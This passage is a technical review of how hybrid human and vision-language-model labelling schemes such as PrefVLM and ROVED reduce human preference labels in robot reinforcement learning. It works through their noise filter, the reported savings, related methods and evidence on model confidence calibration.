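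Uncertain pairs that the oracle hasn't labeled aren't used to train the reward model, but they remain in the pool. In PrefVLM's pseudocode, the filter sorts the pool again every time the reward model is updated, so a label it keeps in one round can move to the uncertain group later, when the reward model has learned more. A wrong label that the filter keeps early on therefore has some chance of reaching the oracle later.

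Ghosh and colleagues set a much lower cap in PrefVLM, sending at most 5% of the batch size to a person each round. They don't state the batch size, but 5% of 128 would be about six pairs. PrefVLM also has no label for a tie, whereas ROVED records one if both segments have exactly the same summed similarity. The difference hardly matters, because two sums of 50 decimal numbers are almost never equal.

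PrefVLM's pseudocode also differs from the paper's text in how it picks pairs for the person to label. In the text, the system draws them at random from the uncertain group. In the pseudocode, it draws them from every pair that lacks a human label, including pairs whose labels the filter had accepted. But the pseudocode limits the number drawn to the size of the uncertain group, so the difference is probably a careless error in the pseudocode. Either way, the system picks at random within the group and doesn't rank the pairs by how useful an answer would be.

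#### How long an oracle budget lasts

If the oracle has a budget of 2,500 labels, 2,250 remain after the opening batch of 250. At 32 per round, those last about 70 rounds, or 211,000 steps. They could last longer, because the oracle receives fewer than 32 pairs when the uncertain group has fewer than 32.

If the oracle is a person working at the pace of Christiano's contractors, the opening batch takes 13 to 21 minutes and each later round takes 1.6 to 2.7 minutes. The total is only 2.1 to 3.5 hours, but it is spread over about 70 short sessions during the robot's training, and somebody has to be available for each one.

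The budgets on Ghosh and colleagues' project page range from 1,000 labels for closing a door to 5,000 for opening a drawer. A budget of 1,000 lasts only about 23 rounds, or 70,000 steps, and the opening batch uses a quarter of it before filtering begins.

The reward model trains on 30,000 labels in total, so with a budget of 2,500 the oracle supplies about 8% of them. At 128 pairs per round, the pool needs about 700,000 steps to reach that size. By the time the oracle's budget runs out, it holds only about 9,300 pairs. This means that more than two thirds of the labels come from the VLE after the oracle has stopped. (One sentence in the ROVED paper has the whole procedure stop when either budget runs out, but then the pool could never reach 30,000. PrefVLM's pseudocode continues with VLE labels alone, and ROVED presumably does too.)

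### How the filter sorts the labels

Ghosh and colleagues took the filter from *RIME*, a method for training on labels that a teacher sometimes gets wrong at random. The filter relies on the common finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. A wrong label should therefore stand out early in training, because it conflicts with the pattern the reward model has learned from the other labels.

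The filter measures the conflict with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that favours one segment, this simplifies to

$$D = -\ln P$$

where $P$ is the reward model's probability that the segment the VLE chose is the better one. It is the same number as the label's cross-entropy loss.

#### The lower threshold

The filter needs a value of $D$ above which a label is suspicious. *RIME* derives one from an assumption about the correct labels, namely that none of them has a loss above some number $\rho$. The reward model then gives every correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label on the same pair gets what is left, which is at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$. Its divergence must therefore satisfy

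$$D \ge -\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For example, with $\rho = 0.1$, every correct label has a probability of at least 90.5%, so every wrong label has a probability of at most 9.5%. If the assumption holds, any label with a probability above 9.5% must be correct.

The threshold used in practice adds a margin for safety:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\text{KL}}$$

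PrefVLM and ROVED both set $\alpha$ to 0.5, as in the derivation. $s_{\text{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $\beta_t$ is a weight that shrinks during training. The scheme keeps every label with $D < \tau_{\text{lower}}$.

The weak point is the estimate of $\rho$. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so the filter uses the largest loss among the labels it trained on in the previous update. This estimate relies on those labels being correct. If some were wrong, $\rho$ is not based only on correct labels and the guarantee fails.

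The approximation is also inaccurate when the reward model fits badly. The exact bound falls towards zero as $\rho$ grows, so a poor fit should make the filter very strict. The approximate formula, without the $\beta$ term, falls only until $\rho = 2$, where it equals 0.31, and then rises. At $\rho = 5$, the exact bound is 0.007 and the formula gives 0.89. RIME starts with $\rho$ at infinity, which makes the threshold infinite too, so the filter keeps every label at first. This probably helps, because a strict filter based on an untrained reward model would reject labels more or less at random.

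#### The upper threshold

The upper threshold is fixed:

$$\tau_{\text{upper}} = 3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$$

A label exceeds the upper threshold when $P$ is below 0.001. The scheme then flips the label to favour the other segment and trains on the flipped label. Labels between the two thresholds are uncertain. RIME leaves those pairs out of training, while PrefVLM and ROVED choose which of them to ask the oracle about.

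The table shows what happens to five labels under two assumed values of $\rho$, before the $\beta$ term is added. When $\rho = 0.1$, the lower threshold is 2.35, so the scheme keeps labels with $P$ above about 0.095. When $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 0.94 and the scheme keeps only labels with $P$ above about 0.39.

| Reward model's probability for the VLE's label | Divergence | With ρ = 0.1 | With ρ = 0.5 |
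|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | Keep | Eligible for the oracle |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | Eligible for the oracle | Eligible for the oracle |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Flip | Flip |

The $\beta$ term makes the filter more lenient, especially early on. As the robot learns, it reaches situations the reward model wasn't trained on, where correct labels can also have high losses. $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1. If the divergences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the term adds 1.5 to the threshold at the start and 0.5 at the end. With $\rho = 0.5$, the scheme keeps labels with $P$ above 0.087 at the start and above 0.24 at the end.

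The reward model can quite easily reach the one-in-a-thousand probability required for flipping a label. It scores each time step between −1 and 1, and $P$ depends on the difference between two sums of 50 scores. $P$ falls below 0.001 when the sums differ by 6.9, an average of only 0.14 per step. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels could be that confident and still be wrong.

Flipping is also the riskiest of the three outcomes. When the VLE and the reward model conflict most, the scheme always flips the VLE's label to match the reward model and never asks the oracle. If the VLE was right, the flipped label reinforces the reward model's mistake.

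#### Evidence for the two thresholds

Both thresholds helped in *RIME*'s tests, which used a scripted teacher with random errors. On Meta-World's button-pressing task with 30% of labels wrong, the robot succeeded 26% of the time with neither threshold, 35% with only the flipping threshold, 51% with only the lower threshold, and 80% with both. Replacing the moving lower threshold with a fixed one gave 65% at best. These are averages over five runs that varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 28 points for the full method.

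RIME also trained the reward model during the exploration phase to imitate the reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the filter didn't start from a random network. On the same task, leaving this step out lowered success from 80% to 65%. Neither PrefVLM nor ROVED describes this step. Their 250 opening labels seem to serve the same purpose, and should serve it better because they concern the actual task.

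### The filter measures disagreement, not the VLE's confidence

Ghosh and colleagues write in the ROVED paper that the VLE "defers to the oracle only when confidence is low", and they describe the uncertain pairs as ones that both the VLE and the reward model struggle to label. The formulas don't match that description. With $\rho = 0.1$, a pair goes into the uncertain group when $P$ is between 0.001 and 0.095, which means that the reward model assigns a probability of at least 90% to the VLE being wrong.

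The filter measures disagreement between the VLE and the reward model, and treats it as a sign that the VLE may have made a mistake. The scheme records which segment has the larger similarity sum but not the margin, so the filter can't take the VLE's confidence into account.

Suppose the VLE picks one of two drawer clips because its score is very slightly higher. The reward model hasn't been trained on anything like either clip and gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Neither model has a good basis for choosing, but the divergence is only 0.69, so the scheme can keep the VLE's label and train on it.

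The same thing happened in *RIME*'s experiments with 30% errors, where the lower threshold settled at 0.972 on a walking task and 0.711 on button pressing. Both are above 0.693, the divergence of an evenly split pair. On button pressing, the filter eventually kept any label with a probability above 49%, which is almost the same as keeping every label the reward model agreed with. Ghosh and colleagues don't report where the threshold settled in their runs.

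One of the methods Lee and colleagues used in PEBBLE does nearly the opposite. It asks the teacher about the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, which ROVED leaves to the VLE.

ROVED's choice makes sense for two reasons. When the two learners disagree, the oracle's answer will correct one of them unless the segments are equally good, whereas an evenly split pair may already have the right label. In many evenly split pairs, the two segments are also about equally good, so a wrong label does less harm and a person may not know the answer either.

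The two learners also use different information, which makes their disagreements more useful. The VLE uses camera images, while the reward model uses only the robot's action and 39 numbers from the simulator that describe the scene. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the drawer, the VLE may choose the wrong clip while the reward model still has accurate numbers. The filter can catch that kind of mistake, but not one that both learners make, which could happen because both train on the same oracle labels.

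#### What happens when the errors aren't random

The argument against ROVED's choice is that the label depends on the VLE alone wherever the reward model has no prediction. If the VLE's errors cluster there, the filter will miss them. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME for this weakness in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They flipped a fixed share of a scripted teacher's labels, either at random or on the pairs where the reward model's prediction was closest to 50%.

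Errors near 50% usually lowered the final score more than random errors did. With 30% of labels wrong, a simulated cheetah learning to run scored 182 when the errors were near 50% and 473 when they were random. For a four-legged robot, the scores were 195 and 313. On the walking task, random errors lowered the score more, with 498 for errors near 50% and 363 for random ones. Each score is an average over five runs that varied widely, so only the cheetah result looks clear.

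Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods without a filter, using several kinds of non-random error. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the cheetah cases, 63% of the walking cases and 56% of the four-legged cases. A filter designed for random errors can evidently do worse than no filter when the errors follow a pattern.

Real model teachers make patterned errors. When Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a generative VLM, as the teacher, many of its wrong labels were on pairs of similar-looking images. The smallest version got 46% of labels wrong when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, yet the controller learned far more than it did from the same share of random errors. The two larger versions showed no such advantage, although Li and colleagues ran those only once. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, no version taught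 the robot to succeed.

None of these experiments included an oracle. ROVED has one, and its answers also change the VLE, so the VLE's errors may become less common as training proceeds. But the oracle labels only pairs from the uncertain group, which excludes evenly split pairs unless the lower threshold falls below 0.693. When they are excluded, the oracle can correct their labels only indirectly, by improving the VLE or the reward model.

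### How the VLE learns from the oracle

An off-the-shelf VLE has mostly seen photographs and videos unlike the images from a simulator. To adapt it, Ghosh and colleagues freeze both encoders and add a small network after each one, $\mathcal G_L$ for text and $\mathcal G_I$ for images. The similarity now compares the outputs of these added layers:

$$r_t^{\text{vle}} = \cos\big(\mathcal G_L(F_L(l)),\; \mathcal G_I(F_I(o_t))\big)$$

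Each added network has two layers, with 256 and 64 units. Training only these networks takes much less compute than training the whole VLE, which would also need far more than a few hundred labels.

The added layers form two separate networks, one for the text vector and one for the image vector, and both start with random weights. This probably scrambles the match between text and images that the VLE learned in its original training. If so, the VLE's first labels in ROVED depend heavily on the 250 oracle labels, and the original training mainly provides useful image features. That would also explain why the oracle has to label a batch before the VLE labels anything.

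Two losses train the added layers. The first is the same preference loss that trains the reward model, with the VLE's similarities in place of the reward model's scores. If the oracle prefers the clip in which the drawer moves, the loss pulls the images in that clip towards the text "open a drawer" and pushes the images in the other clip away. This loss uses only the oracle's labels, because training the VLE on its own labels would reinforce its existing mistakes.

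#### The inverse-dynamics loss

The second loss needs no labels from anyone. It takes two consecutive images, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and asks a small network $f$ to work out which action $a_t$ the robot took between them:

$$\big\lVert f\big(\mathcal G_I(F_I(o_t)),\, \mathcal G_I(F_I(o_{t+1}))\big) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

The robot recorded its own action, so the correct answer is always available. Each round of 3,000 steps adds about 3,000 new examples, compared with at most 32 new labels from the oracle.

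The method adds this loss because the robot's behaviour keeps changing. Most of the oracle's early labels compare clips of a robot that can't yet do the task. To fit those labels, the image layers might only have to detect whether the gripper is near the drawer, and they could discard everything else. Later, the gripper is always near the drawer, and the VLE has to distinguish a firm grip on the handle from a loose one. If the layers have discarded that detail, the VLE's labels get worse as the robot improves. Predicting actions forces the layers to retain small differences in position, because one action moves the gripper only slightly. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this loss, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell.

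The loss trains only the image layers, so it can't teach the VLE which images match the text. The VLE has to learn that from the oracle. The network can also usually work out the action by watching the arm alone, so the loss requires the image layers to track whether the drawer has moved only when its movement helps reveal the action.

In Ghosh and colleagues' pseudocode, the VLE trains only while some of the human budget remains. This is also puzzling, because they write in the PrefVLM paper that the inverse-dynamics loss lets the VLE adapt as the robot's behaviour changes throughout training. With a budget of 2,500 and ROVED's settings, the VLE could stop learning after about 217,000 steps, including the exploration phase, and still label more than 20,000 pairs after that. If the code works this way, the loss can't help the VLE adapt to anything the robot does later, and can only give it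 more general image features before its training stops.

Old labels don't benefit from the adaptation either. The pseudocode stores the VLE's label when it first draws a pair and never relabels the pair with the improved VLE. A mistake from the first round stays in the pool until the reward model's prediction differs from the label enough for the filter to flag it. Relabelling the whole pool after each update would be quick, since a VLE could label even 30,000 pairs in less than five minutes.

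## How much human labelling have these schemes saved?

In simulation, PrefVLM and ROVED needed about half as many oracle labels as PEBBLE on most tasks, and ROVED needed 80% fewer on the drawer-opening task. These figures come from five training runs per task, and the "human" labels almost certainly came from a program.

### The reported savings

Ghosh and colleagues tested PrefVLM on five Meta-World tasks, with 1,000 oracle labels per task. They ran PEBBLE, which trains on oracle labels alone, with 1,000 labels per task and again with 2,000. PrefVLM did better than PEBBLE did with 1,000 labels and at least as well as PEBBLE did with 2,000.

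ROVED's tests covered eight tasks. On most of them, Ghosh and colleagues found that it matched PEBBLE with half the labels. They report larger savings for pressing a button (63.5%), sweeping a cube into a hole (66.6%) and opening a drawer (80%). The project page gives the budgets for four of the tasks:

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE, smaller budget | PEBBLE, larger budget | Saving against the larger budget |
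|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Press a button | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

The button budgets give a saving of 62.5%, so the paper's 63.5% is probably a slip.

The amount of work saved differs greatly between tasks, which the percentages don't show. On the drawer, ROVED saves 20,000 labels, or 17 to 28 hours at the pace of Christiano's contractors. On the door, it saves 1,000 labels, or 50 to 83 minutes. For someone who only wants a robot to close doors, setting up the VLE would probably take longer than the labelling it saves. Other estimates of the time per label are much higher. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PRIMT* that 10,000 human preferences take about 84 hours, or 30 seconds each. At that rate, the drawer saving would be 168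 hours.

### Did ROVED really need half the labels?

Both papers plot success as learning curves and give no table of final success rates. "Matched" therefore means that two averaged curves ended close together, a loose standard with five runs.

The label budgets tested are also far apart. On the door task, ROVED had 1,000 labels. PEBBLE did worse with the same number and about as well with 2,000. Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether 1,200 would have been enough. If it was, ROVED saved 17% of the labels, not 50%. By the same reasoning, the saving could be anywhere from 25% to 62.5% on the button task and from 67% to 80% on the drawer task. The savings would be larger if ROVED could have managed with fewer labels than it received, which is possible. The drawer result is the most convincing because even the low end of its range is a large saving.

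To set the budgets, Ghosh and colleagues first ran PEBBLE with between 1,000 and 30,000 labels and looked for the smallest number that gave a success rate above 50% on each task. A robot that fails nearly half the time isn't much use, and the saving could be quite different at a 95% success rate. They say they set the budgets according to task complexity, but don't explain how they chose ROVED's share. If they tried several budgets for ROVED and reported the smallest one that worked, a lucky set of runs could have made the saving look bigger.

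Videos on Ghosh and colleagues' project page show that PEBBLE could complete some tasks even with its smaller budget, though it closed the door inefficiently and needed several attempts at the button and the window. If closing the door inefficiently were good enough, ROVED would have saved no labels, since both methods had 1,000.

In a test that depends less on the choice of budget, Ghosh and colleagues' PrefVLM paper reports results for varying numbers of labels on two tasks, opening a door and closing a drawer. PrefVLM's success rate rose faster than PEBBLE's as labels were added, which is consistent with a real saving.

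### Stronger baselines

Since PEBBLE was published in 2021, other methods have reduced the number of labels it needs. Two of them, SURF and MRN, do this without a VLE. SURF also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions about unlabelled comparisons, and MRN takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model.

Ghosh and colleagues ran SURF and MRN only with ROVED's budget. Both did somewhat better than PEBBLE and worse than ROVED on every task, but the experiment doesn't show how many labels they would need to match ROVED. If a task took PEBBLE 2,000 labels, SURF 1,500 and ROVED 1,000, for example, ROVED would save 50% of the labels compared with PEBBLE but only 33% compared with SURF. The PrefVLM experiments didn't include SURF or MRN.

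SURF is the more useful comparison because it also adds automatic labels to the oracle's. The main difference is that SURF gets them from the reward model's predictions, while ROVED gets them from the VLE. Running SURF with more oracle labels would show how many the VLE itself replaces.

### Who gave the labels?

Ghosh and colleagues don't describe recruiting annotators, what the annotators saw or how long they took, either in the two papers or on the project page. A scripted teacher would be the usual choice, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues note.

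The number of labels also suggests that they came from a script. For the four tasks in the table, one run each of ROVED, SURF, MRN and PEBBLE at both budgets takes 77,500 labels, and five runs take 387,500. The runs couldn't share labels because each robot produces its own clips. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, people would have needed between 320 and 540 hours, and that covers only half of ROVED's tasks and none of the pilot runs or ablations. Researchers would surely have mentioned that much human work.

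A program therefore seems to have given the labels using the simulator's true reward, in which case the saving in human work could be smaller than the reported percentages.

### Transfer between tasks

The largest savings come from reusing a VLE that has already learned from the oracle on a related task. With PrefVLM, Ghosh and colleagues transferred the VLE from closing a door to closing a drawer, and from closing a window to opening one. The robot needed 500 labels on the new task to match PEBBLE with 2,000, a saving of 75%. With ROVED, they transferred it from opening a door to opening a drawer, and reused the window tasks. The drawer task took as few as 2,500 labels, compared with PEBBLE's 25,000. They report savings of 75 to 90% and call them cumulative, but these percentages count only the labels spent on the new task.

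Including the labels for the original task changes the saving considerably when both tasks need few labels. In the PrefVLM experiments, learning to close the window took 1,000 labels and learning to open it took another 500. PEBBLE would have needed 4,000 for the two tasks, so the saving is 62.5%. If somebody only wanted the window opened, the total of 1,500 would save just 25% compared with PEBBLE. Training PrefVLM directly on that task would have taken only 1,000 labels.

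The drawer result holds up much better. The project page doesn't list a budget for opening a door, but PrefVLM used 1,000 labels for it and PEBBLE used 2,000. On those figures, the door and drawer together take 3,500 labels with transfer and 27,000 with PEBBLE, a saving of 87%. Even if only the drawer matters, 3,500 labels is fewer than the 5,000 ROVED needed to learn it from scratch.

All of these pairs are closely related, so the results say little about transfer to a task with a different kind of movement.

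### Gemini as the oracle

In a separate experiment, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle and copied the set-up of Wang and colleagues' RL-VLM-F, in which a generative VLM compares single images. RL-VLM-F used 20,000 Gemini labels per task. ROVED used 10,000 and did as well or better on the few tasks they could afford to test.

This saves no human work, but it halves the cost of the queries. At about 5 seconds per query, it also cuts the querying time from 28 hours to 14 if the queries run one after another.

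This experiment provides some evidence that the method doesn't need a perfect oracle, which the scripted runs can't show. ROVED sent Gemini the comparisons on which the VLE and the reward model disagreed, and the robot still learned even though Gemini makes mistakes.

### Which parts of the schemes produce the saving?

Ghosh and colleagues removed parts of each scheme to see what would happen. The table combines the results from both papers.

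| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| VLE similarity used directly as the reward | No meaningful success |
| VLE labels only | No meaningful success |
| VLE labels with the filter but no oracle | No significant improvement |
| Oracle labels on randomly chosen pairs | Better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, worse than the full scheme |
| Oracle labels, but no adaptation of the VLE | Success rises, then falls |
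| Adaptation without the inverse-dynamics loss | Success rises, then falls |

The filter does not help without an oracle. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on bad labels is poor at identifying which labels to keep, so filtering amplifies the errors. The oracle's labels give the filter a reliable basis for that choice.

The scheme still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels when the oracle's comparisons were chosen at random. Much of the gain therefore comes from having many VLE labels that don't need the oracle, and from using the oracle's answers to improve the VLE. Sending the oracle the right comparisons adds to this gain.

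Routing may contribute less than the table suggests, because the random version also leaves out the filter. That version therefore trains on wrong VLE labels that the full scheme would have discarded or flipped. Part of the gap between the two versions must come from those labels rather than from the choice of questions. A cleaner test would keep the filter and change only which comparisons the oracle receives.

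Another useful test, which Ghosh and colleagues don't report, would be to stop asking the oracle after the first batch of 250 labels. If the robot still learned well, the savings would come mostly from adapting the VLE once at the start, and nobody would need to answer questions throughout training.

For Ghosh and colleagues, adapting the VLE mattered more than which VLE they started with. Replacing LIV with DecisionNCE on the sweeping task brought only a slight improvement. Leaving the VLE unadapted caused the success rate to drop later in training.

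### Using symmetry in place of labels

Some methods save labels without deferring any comparisons. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, improve a VLE by fine-tuning it with information about which images should get the same reward. Their method, SAFT, uses the symmetries that many tasks have. For example, when a robot balances a pole on a cart, a pole leaning 15 degrees left is exactly as good as one leaning 15 degrees right, but an off-the-shelf VLE may give the two images different scores.

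SAFT corrects this with a loss that needs no labels:

$$L = \beta\,\text{std}(r, r_1^+, \ldots, r_p^+) - (1-\beta)\,\text{std}(r, r_1^-, \ldots, r_n^-)$$

Here $r$ is the VLE's reward for an image, $r_i^+$ are its rewards for equivalent images, such as the mirror image, and $r_j^-$ are its rewards for images that should score differently, such as the same picture upside down. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training makes the rewards for equivalent images more alike and spreads the others apart. Without this spreading, a VLE could satisfy the loss by giving every image the same reward. For a task with no such symmetry, Koussios and colleagues use a different loss that makes the reward change in proportion to the robot's state.

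To estimate the labels saved, they trained the same VLE on preference labels until the robot performed as well as it did with SAFT, and counted the comparisons. The results are averages over five runs:

- 670 comparisons for driving a car up a hill
- 5,608 for balancing a pole
- 8,755 for turning a cube in a robot hand
- 13,516 for reaching a target with an arm

These counts probably overstate what SAFT would save in practice. A script labelled pairs of consecutive frames, which look almost identical, so a person could hardly judge them. Each label also only shows whether the last small movement helped. Comparing longer or more varied segments would probably have required far fewer labels.

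Koussios and colleagues also trained the VLE beforehand on the simulator's true reward until it could partly solve each task, which took 960 updates for the pole and 4,320 for the cube. That reward wouldn't be available on a real robot, so people might have to supply the same information through labels. SAFT can work without this earlier training. A VLE that hadn't received it failed to teach pole balancing alone but succeeded with SAFT. However, SAFT can't help if the VLE starts with no information about what the task looks like.

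SAFT also requires human work and extra training time that the count doesn't include. Someone has to find the symmetries for each task, and training on the cube took 63 hours instead of 29.

### Spreading ten labels over thousands of comparisons

The largest saving comes from VOTP, the method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It uses only 10 labelled comparisons to label up to 50,000 more. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each segment into a vector, so that similar movements are close together. Optimal transport then matches the labelled segments to the unlabelled ones at the lowest total distance. This produces a table of weights $\mu$, where a high weight means that two segments are a good match.

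Suppose a person preferred clip $A$, where the drawer moves, to clip $B$, where the gripper hovers. To compare two new clips, $X$ and $Y$, VOTP calculates

$$s = \frac{\mu_{AX}\,\mu_{BY} - \mu_{BX}\,\mu_{AY}}{1/4}$$

If $X$ matches $A$ with a weight of 0.4 and $B$ with 0.1, and $Y$ matches $A$ with 0.1 and $B$ with 0.4, then $s = (0.16 - 0.01)/0.25 = 0.6$. The score is positive because $X$ resembles $A$, the better clip, so VOTP labels $X$ as better. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up the evidence from all of them and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. It discards new comparisons with scores close to zero.

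Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on four Meta-World tasks and four simulated walking and hopping datasets, with five runs of each. The table gives average success rates for Meta-World and normalised scores for walking and hopping.

| Training labels | Meta-World | Walking and hopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels only | 31.0% | 65.3 |
| 10 labels with SURF | 51.0% | 59.5 |
| 10 labels with LiRE | 64.0% | 83.2 |
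| 10 labels with VOTP | 67.6% | 92.8 |
| Scripted labels for every comparison | 80.1% | 92.4 |

Without extra labels, a robot needed about 1,000 comparisons on Meta-World to match one trained on the true reward. On door opening, VOTP matched it with 10 comparisons, a saving of about 99%. But the video network may contribute less to this saving than it seems to. LiRE, which extracts more information from each label by building a ranked list of segments, came within 4 percentage points of VOTP on Meta-World without any vision model. SURF also did much better there than training on the 10 labels alone, which is another reason to test it against ROVED at larger label budgets.

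VOTP's savings aren't directly comparable with ROVED's, because VOTP learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, while ROVED's robot keeps producing new behaviour, which 10 early labels might not cover.

#### VOTP on a real arm

Scripted teachers gave the labels for all but one of the simulated datasets, but Luu and colleagues also tested a real Sawyer robot arm, for which a person labelled 5 comparisons for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. With VOTP, the arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at the banana and 7 of 10 at the drawer, compared with 5 of 10 at each with the human labels alone. These differences are too small to be reliable with only 10 attempts.

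Labelling was also a small part of the human work. For each task, somebody controlled the arm from a keyboard to record 50 demonstrations, half of them successful. Marking each one as a success or a failure would have taken 50 more judgments and produced 625 comparisons between a success and a failure. Reducing the labels from 50 to 5 therefore saves very little of the total work.

### Measured savings in human work

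The person who taught the Sawyer arm gave only 15 labels, too few to show how much time a hybrid scheme saves. Studies outside robotics have measured this on a larger scale. In *AuditoryHuM* (2026), a study of labelling sound recordings, a multimodal model wrote the labels and a second model scored how well each one matched its recording. One annotator then relabelled the 4% with the lowest scores, about 200 recordings, in 1.1 hours. According to the paper, relabelling everything would take 28.2 hours, so the scheme saved 96% of that time.

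That percentage mostly reflects the decision to stop at 4% of the labels. The annotator stopped when further work was only slightly improving the matching score, but a model produced that score and may have missed errors in the other 96%.

Savings can also vary widely within one project. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that sharing the work with a model reduced human labour by 27%, 52% and 85% on three types of problem in online videos. Per video, a commercial model cost 34% to 51% as much as a person's label, and a model on local machines cost 6.8% as much. For the problem type with the 27% reduction, running the commercial model on every video would have cost more than it saved.

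## Does a model's confidence track its errors on robot data?

A model's confidence tracks its errors on robot data only roughly. Vision-language models abstain more often and make more mistakes when two robot images are hard to tell apart. But they still answer about a quarter of the hardest comparisons, and more than a third of those answers are wrong. The robot studies mostly count abstentions and mistakes without asking the model for a numerical confidence, so the evidence on stated confidence comes from tests on other kinds of images.

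### Four ways to measure confidence

Suppose a model labels $N$ comparisons. Label $i$ comes with a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Four measures describe how well the confidence matches the errors:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups labels with similar confidence into bins. In each bin $b$, containing $n_b$ labels, it compares the average confidence with the share of right labels. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Jung and colleagues' 22-point gap for GPT-4-turbo is an ECE of 0.22.

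$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

- **The area under the ROC curve (AUROC)** is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures discrimination alone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
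- **The risk-coverage curve** shows the error rate among the labels a scheme keeps (the risk) as it keeps a larger share of them (the coverage), starting with the most confident. If confidence is informative, the risk is low at first and climbs as coverage grows.

For example, two models each label 100 comparisons and get 80 right. Model A gives every label a confidence of 80%. Model B gives 99% to its right labels and 95% to its wrong ones. People answer the comparisons that the scheme defers, and in this example they are always right.

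| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong labels left after deferring the 20 least confident | 16 on average | 0 |
| Questions asked if the scheme defers everything below 90% | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong labels left with that 90% threshold | 0 | 20 |

With a budget of 20 questions, model B is far more useful, because the scheme only needs to pick out the most doubtful labels. With a fixed threshold of 90%, the scheme sends none of model B's labels to people and keeps all 20 mistakes. A small set of human labels would expose this problem, and raising the threshold to 97% would solve it. No threshold can help model A, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels. Yet model A has the better ECE and Brier score, so a good result on either doesn't mean a model is suitable for deferral.

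Some robotics papers instead measure confidence that the robot itself will succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability that a robot's current attempt will succeed, and *CalVLA* (2026) trains a robot to be less confident in attempts that fail. A model could be good at predicting a robot's success and still be bad at comparing two clips.

### How abstention changes with the difficulty of a comparison

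While developing SPEAR, Wu and colleagues tested five open VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 families. They took pairs of frames from a single demonstration of each task and varied the number of frames between them. Frames three steps apart look almost identical, while frames 30 steps apart usually show different stages of the task. In the prompt, they encouraged the models to abstain when in doubt.

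The table gives averages over the five models and up to four Meta-World tasks. The last two columns show what would happen to 1,000 pairs if a scheme asked people about every pair the model abstained on and kept the model's answers for the rest.

| Frames apart | Abstained | Right when they answered | Deferred per 1,000 | Wrong labels kept per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 759 | 93 |
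| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 705 | 45 |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 674 | 9 |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 483 | 4 |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 283 | 2 |

The counts are approximate because the averages weight each task equally, even though the models answered more pairs on some tasks than on others. Allowing for this raises the 93 wrong labels in the top row to about 97.

The models abstain less and make fewer mistakes as the frames get further apart. But they still answer many near-identical pairs wrongly instead of abstaining. At gaps of 1–5 frames, a hybrid scheme would keep 241 labels, and 93 of them would be wrong. On the soccer and button-pressing tasks, the answers at this distance were right only 54% and 56% of the time, barely better than chance. With 1,000 pairs at each distance, 138 of the 153 wrong labels would come from frames ten steps apart or less.

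The easy pairs have the opposite problem. At gaps of 21–30 frames, people would have to answer 483 comparisons, which would take 24 to 40 minutes at the pace of Christiano's contractors. How many mistakes this prevents depends on how accurate the models would have been if forced to choose, which Wu and colleagues don't report. Asking people would prevent about four mistakes if the models would have been as accurate as they were on the pairs they answered, and about 240 if they would have been guessing. Repeating the test without the option to abstain would measure that accuracy and make it possible to calculate the AUROC of abstention as a warning of errors.

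A scheme could also use image similarity, sending near-identical pairs to people even when the model gives an answer. For pairs 1–5 frames apart, this would add 241 questions and prevent up to 93 mistakes, or at best one for every 2.6 extra questions. That would be worthwhile if people can see differences that the models missed.

Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 92.3% with this prompt and conclude that VLM feedback is reliably accurate in their set-up. This average depends heavily on how many pairs differ widely in progress. Early in training, when the robot hasn't yet moved the drawer, most pairs may show little difference in progress, so the accuracy could be much lower.

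#### Missing tasks and clean demonstrations

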